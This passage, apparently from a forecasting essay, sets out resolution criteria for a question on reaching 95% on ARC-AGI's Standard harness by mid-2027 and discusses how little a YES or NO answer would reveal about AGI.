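| Pass mark | 95.0% or more as published, with no further rounding |
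| Harness | The Standard harness as it stood in ARC Prize's public code on 1 January 2027. Provider Adapter and custom harness scores do not count. |
| Cost | At most $50,000 for the full run, at the price ARC Prize reports with the score |
| Models | Open or closed, if the public can use the model by the deadline |
| Training | Any, unless ARC Prize withdraws the score because of leaked or targeted hidden games |
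| Referee and date | Scores that ARC Prize verifies and publishes before 1 July 2027, as they stand on 15 July |

All six of Astra's Standard runs would have met the cost limit, as the most expensive cost $49,791. The outcome is uncertain because the best Standard score rose steeply during 2026, but the last points may be harder to gain.

AGI could exist whether the question resolves YES or NO. Leading models already come close to a perfect score when they can keep their reasoning, so a rise from 81% to 95% without it would mainly show that they had learned to take better notes. A NO could have mundane causes, such as ARC Prize rewriting the Standard harness or shifting its focus to ARC-AGI-4, or a developer declining to have its model tested.

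More careful wording would not solve this, because the clauses that prevent disputes also make the question narrower. A question that names one version of ARC-AGI gives companies a known target to prepare for, while one that follows ARC Prize's newest test would mean betting on tasks nobody has seen. Forecasters who want to learn about AGI from such a question also have to estimate how likely AGI is by some date if the answer is YES and how likely if it is NO. They can write both numbers down before the result is known. If the numbers are nearly the same, they will learn little about AGI from the answer, even if nobody disputes it.
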